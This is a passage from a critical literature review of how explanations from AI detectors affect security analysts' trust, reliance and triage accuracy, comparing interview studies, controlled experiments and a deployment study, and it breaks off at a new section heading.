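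*Too Much to Trust?*, which supplied the jsmith log, is more substantial. Rastogi and colleagues collected 248 survey responses and interviewed 24 SOC professionals, nine from Tier 1, eleven from Tier 2 and four from Tier 3. They recruited through professional forums, contacts and referrals, and acknowledge that this may over-represent well-connected people. The survey again included screenshots of two dashboards, with feature attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines. The interviews, which produced the main findings, lasted 30 to 70 minutes. In them, some participants also judged explanations a GPT model had written for realistic alerts, such as one about a phishing link.

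Interviewees wanted a short summary of the incident, indicators of compromise (traces of an intrusion, such as a known malicious address) and a clear next step. One said that detailed accounts of the algorithm would slow them down. Interviewees rarely mentioned using fine-grained attribution charts or uncertainty figures during live work. A confidence score was not enough for them without context from their own organisation, such as a machine's value or a user's role or normal behaviour. They had more confidence in an explanation that included such context, for instance that a user had never opened a certain resource at that hour. They also wanted tools to connect related alerts, because an analyst who sees several serious alerts has to work out whether they belong to one attack.

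Evidence of this kind should help with calibration, because analysts can check it. They can look up a domain or ask a user's manager about an odd login, which they can't do with a feature's weight. Rastogi and colleagues group evidence and recommended next steps together as actionable insights, but a recommendation such as "Isolate this machine" gives an analyst no grounds for doubting it. An analyst who reads only the recommendation has very little chance of noticing a mistake that the evidence might have revealed.

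Ndichu and colleagues also report that explanations help more when they are built into analysts' existing workflows than when they appear in separate widgets. The barriers they list are poor integration with other tools, formats that don't correspond to security concepts, and the burden on performance during live investigations. They describe PAIEL, a framework by Kaneko and colleagues that adds network protocol details and other context to a language model's prompt. Analysts judged the resulting explanations more accurate and actionable than those from the baseline models. These ratings suggest that context is valuable, but they don't show that the analysts made better decisions with the explanations.

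Needs also differed by role, so Rastogi and colleagues propose a framework called CORTEX. (This is not the group of language-model agents with the same name mentioned earlier.) CORTEX would show everyone a brief explanation first, then reveal more on request or when an alert moves up a tier. It would adjust the detail to the alert's severity and the analyst's preferences, and learn from which panels people open. Their example is a phishing email sent to a finance department.

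| | What interviewees wanted | What CORTEX would show |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | A summary, known indicators and an action | Score of 91/100; external sender with a known malicious domain; isolate the device |
| Tier 2 | An account that links events across systems | Email received at 08:32, opened at 08:34, hidden code run at 08:35; the device belongs to the finance team lead |
| Tier 3 | Model internals, uncertainty and behaviour over time | Feature contributions, the type of model and the data behind it |

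The division makes sense given how little time Tier 1 analysts have for each alert, but it gives the shortest explanation and the firmest advice to the people often least able to recognise a mistake. If a Tier 1 analyst wrongly closes an alert, no one at Tier 2 sees the fuller explanation. The description of Tier 3 is based on only four people, too few to show what senior analysts in general want.

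The preference for evidence over model internals seems to conflict with what Eriksson and Grov found. Their participants were mostly experienced, had master's degrees and were discussing two sample alerts without time pressure, so they may have been thinking about whether to use a detector in their SOC. Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees talked more about triage, though they also wanted more detail when writing reports or doing forensic work. Someone has good reason to study the model when choosing a detector, but may have no use for that information when there are forty alerts in the queue.

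### Would analysts accept a less accurate AI if it explained itself?

The abstract of *Too Much to Trust?* makes the stronger claim that participants would accept explained outputs even if they were less accurate. The findings offer little support for this. The only example is an analyst who said that extra information that was "60%" accurate could still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when to believe it.

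Whether that is true depends on what happens the other 40% of the time. Suppose a correct explanation saves five minutes. The tool saves time overall only if

0.6 × 5 > 0.4 × minutes lost to a wrong explanation

which means that a wrong explanation must waste less than 7.5 minutes on average. An analyst who follows a false lead through the firewall logs could easily lose more than that, and the calculation leaves out any attack that the wrong explanation causes the analyst to miss.

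There is still a reasonable version of the claim. Imagine an unexplained detector that is right 90% of the time and an analyst who always follows it. An alternative detector is right only 80% of the time, but its explanations help the analyst to spot mistakes. If the analyst follows 95% of its correct advice, and rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision, then matching the first detector requires

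0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × share of wrong advice rejected = 0.90

The analyst would have to reject 70% of the wrong advice. That is possible but difficult, because people who become more suspicious of wrong advice tend to reject more correct advice too, as the analyst with explanations did in the earlier example of 100 alerts.

Analysts' willingness to accept the less accurate detector becomes over-reliance if they accept it because its explanations sound relevant and don't reject more of its mistakes. A wrong alert can easily come with relevant evidence, as it would if jsmith were on holiday. The interviews can't show whether the participants' willingness is over-reliance, because nobody had to act on advice that the researchers knew to be wrong. The analyst hopes to learn from experience, but that requires finding out afterwards which explanations were wrong, and a SOC never finds out for most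 alerts.

Other practitioners are less forgiving of errors. Most of Mink and colleagues' participants still saw the accuracy of machine-learning tools as a key obstacle to adopting them, and one manager said customers throw out a tool whose false positives frustrate them. Eriksson and Grov, however, suggest that a model with more false alerts could sometimes be the better choice if its alerts are easier to understand and analyse. That trade-off is plausible for false alarms that an analyst can dismiss in seconds, but much less plausible for missed attacks, which produce no alert to explain.

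### The trust-explainability curve and the CORTEX pilot

Rastogi and colleagues draw a curve to show how they think explanation affects trust. Trust is low with no explanation, rises as the explanation becomes more detailed, and then falls when further detail confuses or distracts the analyst. The curve fits what several interviewees said about long explanations, but it is not a measurement of how their trust changed.

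The researchers split the interviews into short statements, labelled each for the level of trust and the complexity of the explanation, and turned the labels into scores. In one example, an analyst would trust a system that summarised a threat quickly. The researchers coded this as high trust at moderate complexity but low trust at extreme detail, although the analyst did not rate each level.

The scores in the paper don't show the decline either. A table of supporting data gives two scores out of 10 for each of ten analysts and omits the rest for lack of space. These scores average 4.75 for low-complexity explanations, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. Every analyst's score is higher for the more complex of their two explanations. The evidence for a decline is therefore limited to comments that wordy or obscure explanations might make analysts question the system or ignore them. An analyst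 could ignore an explanation and still trust the detector as much as before.

Some of the labels are hard to defend. One analyst's praise for a box of immediate actions was scored as a trust level of 7 at medium complexity. Another's praise for immediate action steps and information about the weakness the attacker had exploited was scored as a 9 at high complexity. An analyst who lacked permission to see deeper explanations received a 5, although the comment was about access, not trust. Even a carefully measured curve would show how much analysts trust the AI, but not whether they trust it on the right alerts.

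One of CORTEX's own examples shows how a clear explanation can go wrong. The log records a failed password for a user called admin, then a switch by admin to the root account, which has full privileges, and then an outbound connection through a tool called netcat. CORTEX would explain these three lines as an intruder gaining access by brute force, taking control of the machine and possibly stealing data. But brute force means trying many passwords, and the log contains one failed attempt and no successful login. The explanation also labels the sequence with a technique for the Windows command shell, although the command in the log belongs to Unix-like systems. Interviewees asked for this kind of connected account, and an analyst who read it without the log would have no reason to doubt it.

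The paper also reports a small pilot in which analysts triaged ten alerts in a simulated SOC. Average triage time was about 20% lower with CORTEX than with basic explanations (3.3 versus 4.1 minutes per alert). Scores on NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, were 18% lower with CORTEX. Participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with CORTEX, compared with 64% with basic explanations.

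These results are promising but hard to interpret. The paper doesn't report the number of participants or the variation between them, so the differences could be due to chance. It also doesn't report how many triage decisions were correct. Saving 0.8 minutes per alert is a benefit if the analysts found the relevant evidence sooner, but not if they checked less of it. Both versions contained explanations, so the pilot can't show what either adds to an unexplained alert.

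The trust result is the easiest to misread because a model's confidence can differ from its accuracy. Suppose a detector reports 90% confidence in each of ten alerts but is right about only six. An analyst whose trust matched the detector's confidence would trust it too much on the other four. The pilot does not report how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

### What people say they want and what they would do

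Stated preferences depend partly on how researchers ask. In the *Survey Perspective* study, respondents valued feature contributions and preferred attribution charts to long text. In the later interviews, the same kind of chart came well behind indicators and next steps. The difference may reflect the method rather than a change of mind, since people can approve of as many features as they like on a survey list, but have to say what they would look at first when they describe handling an alert. The interviews are probably the better guide to what people want during triage, though they too rely on what people remember or imagine.

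Interviews are a good way to find out what a tool lacks. Eriksson and Grov learnt that analysts wanted to know where a sensor was and how its alerts had performed before, which they couldn't have learnt by working on SHAP. Analysts' preferences can also predict which explanations they will ignore. An attribution chart can't improve triage decisions if nobody opens it during triage, even if it is faithful to the model.

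Stated preferences about explanations are a poor guide to whether people will follow the right advice. An analyst may want short explanations and then miss the detail that would have exposed a mistake, or ask for the model's internals and never look at them. Participants also judge sample explanations without a queue of alerts waiting, and often without knowing whether the AI was right. Finding out what people do with an explanation requires an experiment, such as the one Roch and colleagues ran in 2026.

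## What do controlled experiments show?

In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect trust and decisions by asking 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge to block malicious domains with an AI's help. A domain is the name of a website or server, such as example.com. Attackers register domains to host fake login pages or send commands to infected machines. Blocking a malicious domain can stop an attack, but blocking a legitimate one can cut colleagues off from a supplier or a payroll service. Each participant used only one version of the tool, so nobody could compare versions and guess which one the researchers favoured.

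People who worked with an AI that explained its output reported trusting it less, and they performed no better. They didn't find the task more demanding either, although SOC analysts in earlier interviews had worried that detailed explanations would slow them down. Participants' comments suggest that trust may have fallen because they had their own criteria for judging a domain and could see how the AI separated malicious domains from harmless ones. Suppose the AI flags a domain because its name looks like a random string of letters, while an analyst would first check when someone registered it. The analyst might assume that the AI had also used the registration date until an explanation showed that it hadn't.

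Participants trusted the AI less but didn't perform better, so their trust probably fell for right and wrong advice alike, or fell without changing what they did. If they had been overestimating the AI and the drop in trust had corrected this, they should have rejected more bad advice while still following good advice, and their performance should have improved.

The title suggests the second possibility, that people know the AI's reasons and still rely on it. Equal performance is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, because two groups can perform equally well while relying on the AI to different degrees. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 domains. One group follows 72 correct recommendations and 12 wrong ones. It rejects the other 8 wrong ones, so it makes 72 + 8 = 80 correct decisions. Another group follows 68 correct recommendations and 8 wrong ones. It rejects the other 12 wrong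 ones, so it makes 68 + 12 = 80 correct decisions. The second group relies on the AI less, following 76 recommendations instead of 84.

The experiment could also have missed a small benefit. If its 139 participants formed two equal groups, a standard test would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If the standard deviation of individual accuracy was 10 percentage points, that difference would be 5 points, and the test could easily have missed a real gain of 2 or 3 points.

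Explanations sometimes raise experts' trust instead of lowering it. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) cites an experiment by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf in which explanations of a decision-support system raised trust among domain experts but not among non-experts. The suggested reason is that experts can combine an explanation with what they already know. That could also account for Roch and colleagues' result. Experts, unlike non-experts, can judge the AI's reasons, so they will trust it more if the reasons are good and less if they look wrong or incomplete.

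### Four displays and a rise in trust

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) reports much more encouraging results from 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each person classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives, seeing four alerts on each of four displays. Rajhans rotated the order of the displays so that practice wouldn't favour one of them. Two senior SOC analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand.

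The confidence display used bars and colours to show the AI's estimate of how likely a threat was. The rationale display gave two or three sentences generated by a GPT model. The counterfactual display showed, for example, that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a threat list, and some alerts had sliders for trying other values. The hybrid display showed a confidence bar and a written rationale that users could open.

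| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Judgements changed after the explanation | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Trust and accuracy both rise from left to right, though accuracy did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between the counterfactual and hybrid displays. Participants took the longest with counterfactuals and found them the most demanding.

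Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it is a questionnaire score that doesn't measure whether trust matched the AI's reliability. A fixed template produced the recommendations for every display, so the AI was presumably about equally reliable throughout, yet trust was almost 24 points higher with the highest-scoring display than with the lowest. Both levels of trust probably can't be appropriate. Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI was right, so we can't tell which display brought trust closest to the AI's reliability.

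Trust questionnaires can also measure more than trust. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), people classified intrusion alerts with an AI's help. The study's questionnaire included "I can trust the AI" and "The AI is reliable", but also "I am familiar with the AI". Familiarity is likely to increase with use even if the AI keeps making mistakes.

The accuracy figures are more useful, but they rest on few decisions. The 24 participants each judged four alerts per display, making 96 decisions with each display. They got 62 right (65%) with the worst display and 79 right (82%) with the best, a difference of 17, or fewer than one decision per person.

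The statistical evidence looks surprisingly strong for so little data. Rajhans reports an F statistic of 18.42 for accuracy, which compares the differences between displays with the unexplained variation in people's scores. Someone who triages four alerts can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so luck alone normally makes these scores vary a lot. With the usual variation for four right-or-wrong answers, the same averages would give an F of about 3, which would still be some evidence that the display matters. An F of 18 requires participants to have performed remarkably alike. Participants chose among three labels, but accuracy meant telling real alerts from false ones, so it's unclear how Rajhans scored someone who called a benign anomaly a false positive.

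The larger problem is that, as in the CORTEX pilot, nobody saw the AI's recommendation on its own. If people had reached 80% accuracy with only the recommendation, three of the four displays would have lowered their accuracy. The confidence display is the closest to a control, but it also let users hover to see how the AI's confidence would change if the data changed, which is close to a counterfactual.

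The share of judgements that people changed doesn't show whether their judgements improved. Rajhans describes the 23% changed with the hybrid display as justified changes, but the definition also includes changes for the worse. Novices reportedly accepted some written rationales uncritically, so separate results for analysts and students would help, but the published figures combine the two groups.

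Rajhans is a senior manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software and has a commercial interest in explanations that work. This is a good reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Rajhans also describes the design advice as preliminary because the sample was small.

### Misleading alerts and confident wording

Novices accept written rationales uncritically, which raises the question of whether the wording of an explanation matters as much as its content. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) examined this in a simulated SOC. Participants triaged a stream of alerts that included clearly harmless, clearly malicious, borderline and deliberately misleading cases. The AI recommended a priority and a severity for each alert and briefly explained its recommendation. The researchers recorded decisions,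 response times and overrides, and periodically asked participants to explain their reasoning.

Some participants accepted the AI's advice more quickly and checked it less as the session went on. Others kept checking and overriding its advice after it made an early mistake, even when its later advice was correct. Participants were also more likely to accept firmly worded advice than hedged advice. Firm wording sometimes persuaded sceptics, while some sceptics took cautious wording as confirmation of their doubts.

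The study's design can't show that early mistakes caused the scepticism, because everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. Malamas and Koutras nevertheless report higher override rates among participants "exposed to an early misleading system recommendation". These may have been the people who noticed the mistake. They may have been more careful from the start, in which case they would have overridden the AI more often anyway. A better test would randomly assign half the participants to meet the mistake early and half to meet it late. If these findings are right, an analyst's first day with a tool could affect reliance for months afterwards.

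The evidence about wording has a similar weakness. In a fixed sequence, each alert appears with only one wording, so if the firm wording went with the clearer alerts, people were right to accept it more often. Malamas and Koutras say the effect appeared even when alert quality stayed the same, but they don't describe showing the same alert with both wordings. They also don't give the number of participants or any statistical tests, and not all participants were SOC analysts.

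Malamas and Koutras don't report separate override rates for right and wrong advice either, and they had no group without explanations, so their study is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence about whether explanations help.

### From 47 seconds per alert to 8

Malamas and Koutras treat quicker decisions partly as a sign of growing reliance, while Poinkar and Kazi (2026) present them as a benefit in *An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres*. Their tool, ExTriage, classifies alerts, ranks them by urgency and explains each classification with SHAP and a one-sentence counterfactual. They tested it on 24 professional SOC analysts from three organisations, with 30 alerts for each version. Analysts averaged 47.3 seconds per alert when they saw only the AI's label, 15.4 seconds with SHAP added, and 8.2 seconds with both SHAP and a counterfactual.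 Accuracy was 7.3% higher with both explanations than with SHAP alone.

In principle, this design is stronger than Rajhans's, because all the participants were professionals and one version showed the AI's label with no explanation. But Poinkar and Kazi don't say in what order the analysts used the three versions. If they used them in the order listed, they had already triaged 60 alerts before they reached the full version, and practice could explain part of the increase in speed. It is also unclear from the paper whether each version came with different alerts. If the same 30 were reused, analysts may have remembered some of the answers.

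It is also unclear whether analysts in the slowest condition saw the AI's label. The results section gives 47 seconds as the time for analysts who saw the label, but the summary table calls this an "analyst-only" baseline. If those analysts had no AI advice, part of the time saved came from the label and not the explanations.

Eight seconds is very little time to read a label, a SHAP chart and a counterfactual and then decide, and even less if the analyst also has to check a travel booking or look up an address. ExTriage takes a median of 3.8 seconds to respond, so if the 8.2 seconds include that wait, the analyst has only 4.4 seconds left. Poinkar and Kazi call the result counterintuitive and suggest that counterfactuals help analysts decide on ambiguous alerts. But the times would be the same if analysts had simply started following the label. Rajhans's participants were slowest with counterfactuals,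 though some of those counterfactuals had sliders, while ExTriage's were a single sentence.

Higher accuracy doesn't rule out that analysts were just following the AI's labels, either. Poinkar and Kazi report F1 scores, which combine the share of real attacks found with the share of alarms that are real. The baseline analysts scored 85.1%, analysts using ExTriage 96.0%, and ExTriage alone 97.9% on benchmark data. The last figure may not be directly comparable with the other two, because a third of the alerts in the analyst study were deliberately borderline. If it is comparable, analysts using ExTriage would have scored higher by accepting every label without checking it, and their gain over the baseline could have come from following the AI more often, as in Lai and Tan's experiment. Poinkar and Kazi don't report how often analysts followed wrong labels.

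Poinkar and Kazi also claim better trust calibration, which they measure with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the outcome, with an attack counted as 1 and a harmless event as 0. If an analyst gives jsmith's login a 65% chance of being an attack, the score is

(1 − 0.65)² ≈ 0.12 if it is an attack

(0 − 0.65)² ≈ 0.42 if it is harmless

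Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Adding counterfactuals to SHAP improved the score by 0.089, a substantial change on this scale. But the score measures how good an analyst's probability judgements are, and copying a very accurate AI would improve those too. It's also unclear which outcome the borderline alerts were assigned, since each alert must be coded as 1 or 0 to calculate the score.

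### The fraud analysts who took part twice

An earlier pair of experiments with professional fraud analysts shows how much such results can depend on the set-up. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three analysts to review real online purchases for card fraud. The job resembles alert triage, since analysts work quickly through cases that a model has scored, and most of the cases are innocent. The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's risk score added, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another feature-attribution method, which works on models built from decision trees.

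The analysts were slowest but most accurate in the first stage, when they had no AI. The risk score made them faster but much less accurate, and the explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy. The explanations therefore improved on the score alone, but a company that wanted the most accurate decisions would have done better without the model. If the experiment had left out the first stage, the explanations would have looked like a clear success.

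The set-up was also simpler than the analysts' normal work. Jesus and colleagues chose the transactions so that half were fraudulent, made the analysts either approve or decline each one, and counted every mistake equally. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, who included several of the original researchers, tested whether these simplifications mattered. They repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new transactions, but 15% were fraudulent, as in the real workload, and the analysts could escalate a suspicious one to a senior colleague. Each version had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300.

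The team also added two kinds of sham explanation. One highlighted random features, and the other highlighted irrelevant details such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp. If analysts did just as well with these as with real explanations, the content of the real ones wasn't helping them.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Seconds per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
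| Data and risk score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant details | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

Neither of the main accuracy results held up. The risk score now raised accuracy instead of lowering it, and the explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy, lost revenue or the number of escalations. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer per transaction with SHAP and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter. They saw the explanations last, when practice should have made them faster, so the order is unlikely to explain the delay.

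The revenue measure explains why the new team didn't rely on accuracy. It counts a genuine order as worth four times its value, once for the sale and three times for what the customer is likely to spend later. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, because the shop loses the goods, refunds the cardholder and risks attracting more fraud. Declining a genuine $100 order costs only $80 on average, since many customers pay another way or come back. The formula is

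revenue lost = (3 × value of fraudulent orders approved + 0.8 × value of genuine orders declined) / (4 × value of all genuine orders)

An analyst who approved every order unread would be 85% accurate, better than any row in the table. But if all orders were worth the same, that analyst would lose (3 × 15) / (4 × 85), or about 13% of revenue, a larger loss than in any row. These costs are the researchers' estimates, but they report that varying the estimates didn't change their findings.

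The analysts felt the explanations helped. They said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone. Their confidence was no higher with the sham explanations than with the score alone, and they rated the information they had much lower. They could evidently tell that the sham explanations were poor, yet their decisions were about as good as with the real ones. In interviews afterwards, they asked for context such as how the highlighted features matched past decisions, much like the SOC analysts who wanted similar cases from their own network.

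Three analysts at one merchant are too few to show that explanations never help fraud analysts, let alone security analysts. But the same three analysts had earlier shown a statistically significant benefit from the same types of explanation, which disappeared when the cases and scoring became more realistic.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Control | Task | Trust | Reliance | Accuracy |
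|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roch and colleagues | 139 people with security knowledge | Separate groups with and without explanations | Block malicious domains | Lower with explanations | Continued, according to the title | No improvement |
| Rajhans | 12 analysts, 12 students | No version without an explanation | Triage 16 simulated alerts | 54.2 to 77.9 out of 100, by display | 12–23% of judgements changed | 65–82%, by display |
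| Malamas and Koutras | Number not given; not all analysts | No version without an explanation | Triage a fixed series of alerts | Inferred from behaviour and comments | Rose in some people; others kept overriding | Not reported |
| Poinkar and Kazi | 24 analysts | AI label only | Triage 30 alerts per version | Brier score 0.089 better with counterfactuals than with SHAP alone | Not reported | 7.3% higher with counterfactuals than with SHAP alone |
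| Jesus and colleagues | 3 fraud analysts | Data only; data and score | Approve or decline purchases | Ratings of usefulness only | Not measured | Above score alone, below data only |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | The same 3 | The same, plus sham explanations | Approve, decline or escalate purchases | More confident in own decisions | Not measured | No detectable change |

Neither the largest experiment, by Roch and colleagues, nor the most realistic, by Amarasinghe and colleagues, found an improvement in decisions. The two security studies that found large gains, one by Rajhans and one by Poinkar and Kazi, may have simpler explanations for those gains. This is a reason to give the negative results more weight, but differences in study design probably explain much of the disagreement.

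The experiments compared explanations with very different baselines. Rajhans compared them with other explanations, while Amarasinghe and colleagues compared them with a risk score that had already made analysts faster and more accurate. Comparing an explained AI with no AI at all makes a benefit easier to find, and Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known hospital experiment for doing this. Five anaesthetists were better at predicting dangerous drops in patients' oxygen when they had a model's predictions and SHAP explanations, but the experiment didn't test the predictions alone.

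The kind of cases the analysts saw also mattered. The merchant's system automatically approved orders with a risk score below 500 and declined those above 617, so the analysts mostly saw the orders in between. These were the cases the model was least able to settle, and even a perfectly faithful explanation of them can offer little more than weak evidence in both directions. By contrast, two-thirds of the alerts in Poinkar and Kazi's study were not borderline. An accurate AI is a good guide to clear cases, so analysts who followed it more often would have improved whether or not they understood its reasons.

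Trust probably moved in different directions partly because participants were comparing different things. Each of Rajhans's participants used all four displays, and a bare confidence bar can look inadequate after a panel full of reasons. Roch and colleagues' participants used only one version, so they had no other display to compare it with and could only compare the AI's reasons with their own. The trust column in the table also mixes attitudes towards the AI, the quality of people's probability judgements and their confidence in their own decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues' analysts became more confident in their own decisions, which doesn't necessarily mean that they trusted the model more.

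Sham explanations would make the positive results much easier to interpret. Any extra panel may lead people to look at an alert for longer or take the task more seriously, and Amarasinghe and colleagues' analysts spent about 11 seconds longer on a transaction when the panel contained irrelevant details. If Rajhans's participants had still reached 78% accuracy with counterfactuals about something irrelevant, such as the last digit of an alert's reference number, the reasoning in the real counterfactuals would not have caused the gain.

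## What happens when working security teams use explanations?

Participants in experiments usually have the explanation on screen when they make a decision, but analysts in a working SOC can ignore it, and in one early deployment they mostly did. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, described that deployment in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022). They studied eleven analysts who took turns handling incidents at a large company. A classifier already labelled PDF files and macros (small programs inside documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. The new tool used TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, to rank the ten features that had most influenced each label. It showed features that made a file look malicious as red bars and those that made it look benign as green bars.

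The researchers logged analysts' clicks for 36 days before the tool arrived and 43 days after. The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts in that time, and analysts promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation. They opened an older explanation display for 2 of the 9 alerts promoted before the change, and the new one for 2 of the 8 promoted after it. The researchers also sent all eleven analysts a 16-question survey about trust and satisfaction, and one replied.

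These numbers are too small to compare the two displays, since one more click would have raised the new tool's rate from 25% to 38%. The published figures also leave out the 2,817 alerts that analysts did not promote, even though explanations might have helped them dismiss false alarms. Nyre-Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that the explanations did not improve analysts' accuracy, but the paper contains no accuracy figures. It reports only whether analysts agreed with the classifier, which they did in 15 of the 16 promoted cases with a definite label. That agreement could mean that the classifier was very good or that the analysts followed it too readily.

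### Why the analysts ignored the tool

Part of the problem was where the explanations appeared. Analysts made their decisions in an incident-tracking system that showed the classifier's label, but the explanation was in a collapsible menu in another program. The researchers held a day of training to show people where to find it, but not everyone could attend, and some analysts said they didn't use the tool because they had missed the training.

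Moving the menu might not have been enough, because the analysts' job was to decide whether a file was dangerous, not to check the classifier's reasoning. They could examine the file itself or use other tools they already knew. Working out why one of several detectors had reached its verdict often took longer, and feature names such as "pdf text keyword view" added to the delay.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues had expected explanations to win over sceptical analysts, but these analysts already seemed to trust the classifier. That trust is inferred from their behaviour, because the survey received only one reply. An analyst who never opens an explanation may trust the classifier completely, or may ignore it and decide from other evidence.

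The people who maintained the model were more interested in the tool. The researchers interviewed three of these maintainers, whose work included finding wrong predictions and choosing new training examples. The maintainers wanted to see the model's confidence, clear definitions of the features and the part of a file that had triggered each one. The main maintainer trusted analysts' decisions more than the model's, even though analysts tended to agree with the model. Retraining on those decisions could build analysts' mistakes into the model, though maintainers sometimes redo the investigation before adding a case to the training data.

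### Explanation load

Analysts who do read explanations take on extra work, including reading confidence scores and feature attributions and checking where the AI's evidence came from. Singh and Mulgund (2025), in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*, call this work explanation load. ("Infobesity" is their word for information overload.) They developed the idea from interviews with twelve people, including threat intelligence analysts (who study attackers and their methods), detection engineers and chief information security officers.

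AI can reduce the number of alerts without reducing the total work. Suppose an analyst used to spend two minutes on each of 100 alerts, or 200 minutes. An AI now groups them into 20 cases, each with a written rationale, a confidence score and a list of evidence. If each case takes ten minutes to read and check, the analyst still spends 200 minutes. That time may be better spent, but it hasn't fallen, even though a manager who counted only alerts would report an 80% reduction. The interviews show that professionals notice the burden of reading and checking explanations, but don't measure how many minutes it adds.

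Singh and Mulgund also found that trust cycled between deference and scepticism. University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* reports that, in Singh's research, confidence rises after visible successes and falls after errors or well-known failures. The article warrants some caution because an AI wrote it and university staff edited it. It also gives the number of interviews as 32 instead of 12, without explaining the difference.

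Trust based on recent results can swing even when the AI's reliability stays the same. Suppose a detector is right 80% of the time and an analyst learns the outcome of five of its alerts each week. If the errors are independent, all five alerts will be correct in about 33% of weeks (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and at least two will be wrong in about 26%. An analyst who judged the detector by the previous week would defer to it after the perfect weeks and doubt it after the bad ones. Ignoring recent errors would also be unwise, since a run of mistakes may mean that attackers have found a way around the detector. Analysts need enough confirmed outcomes to tell bad luck from a real decline, and SOCs rarely have them.

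Singh and Mulgund's interviewees also sometimes overrode the AI because they could defend that decision later. Besides being right, a decision might have to hold up in an internal audit or under questioning by lawyers. When teams disagreed with the AI, they got second opinions, required two people to approve the decision, and wrote down their reasons for rejecting its advice.

This can make sense for the analyst without being best for the organisation. Under the earlier cost rule, if a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, an analyst should act when the chance of an attack is above 1/11, or about 9%. But if the analyst would be blamed 50 times as much for a missed attack as for a needless escalation, their own threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. When the AI recommends closing an alert with a 5% chance of being an attack, this analyst will escalate it even if they fully believe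 that estimate. Closing it would cost the organisation less on average.

### Analysts' own explanations

To defend a decision, analysts must explain well why it was right, which they often struggle to do even without AI. In Moosmann and colleagues' study of twelve analysts, 60 of the 72 decisions were correct (83%), but only 22 came with a valid explanation (37% of the correct decisions and 31% of all decisions). The abstract gives 39%, apparently because it leaves out three correct decisions for which analysts gave no explanation (22/57).

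Analysts' performance depended heavily on the case. All twelve recognised that a scheduled scan by the company's own vulnerability scanner was harmless, and eight explained why, using the scanner's entry in a database of company equipment. Eleven correctly dismissed an alarm about developers' network traffic, but only one gave a valid reason. Some analysts confirmed that they had gone by what felt normal. Others repeated the name of the alarm or wrote that the security software had flagged something as malicious, which is true of any alarm from that software.

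Analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly all of what they asked for was in the logs or the equipment database. They had 30 minutes for six cases and struggled to find and filter the information in time. The three best performers compared several log fields with the equipment database and looked for related activity. An explanation tool that brought those records together might help more than one that described the detector's calculation. The study didn't test this, because participants could not use AI.

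The 83% figure may be too high. Moosmann and colleagues count one alarm, about a Windows connectivity check, as false, but they say in a footnote that it was true because the machine involved should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is correct, the nine analysts who called the alarm false were wrong and the other three were right. The number of correct answers would then fall from 60 to 54, or 75%.

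These results provide a human baseline for AI explanations. A language model that identified the true cause of half its alerts would have done better than these analysts, though that rate might seem poor. A fair comparison would give both the same cases, evidence and time, and judge their explanations by the same standard. Judges would also have to ignore fluency, because a model can describe the wrong cause in polished prose and a hurried analyst may know more than they write down.

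Moosmann and colleagues' standard doesn't suit every AI explanation. They wanted explanations to give the cause of the alarm, such as a scheduled scan, so even a perfectly faithful attribution chart would fail their test. They also rejected any explanation that accompanied a wrong decision. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a faithful explanation of a wrong AI output can be especially useful because it may show the analyst where the model went wrong.

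### What analysts ask language models to do

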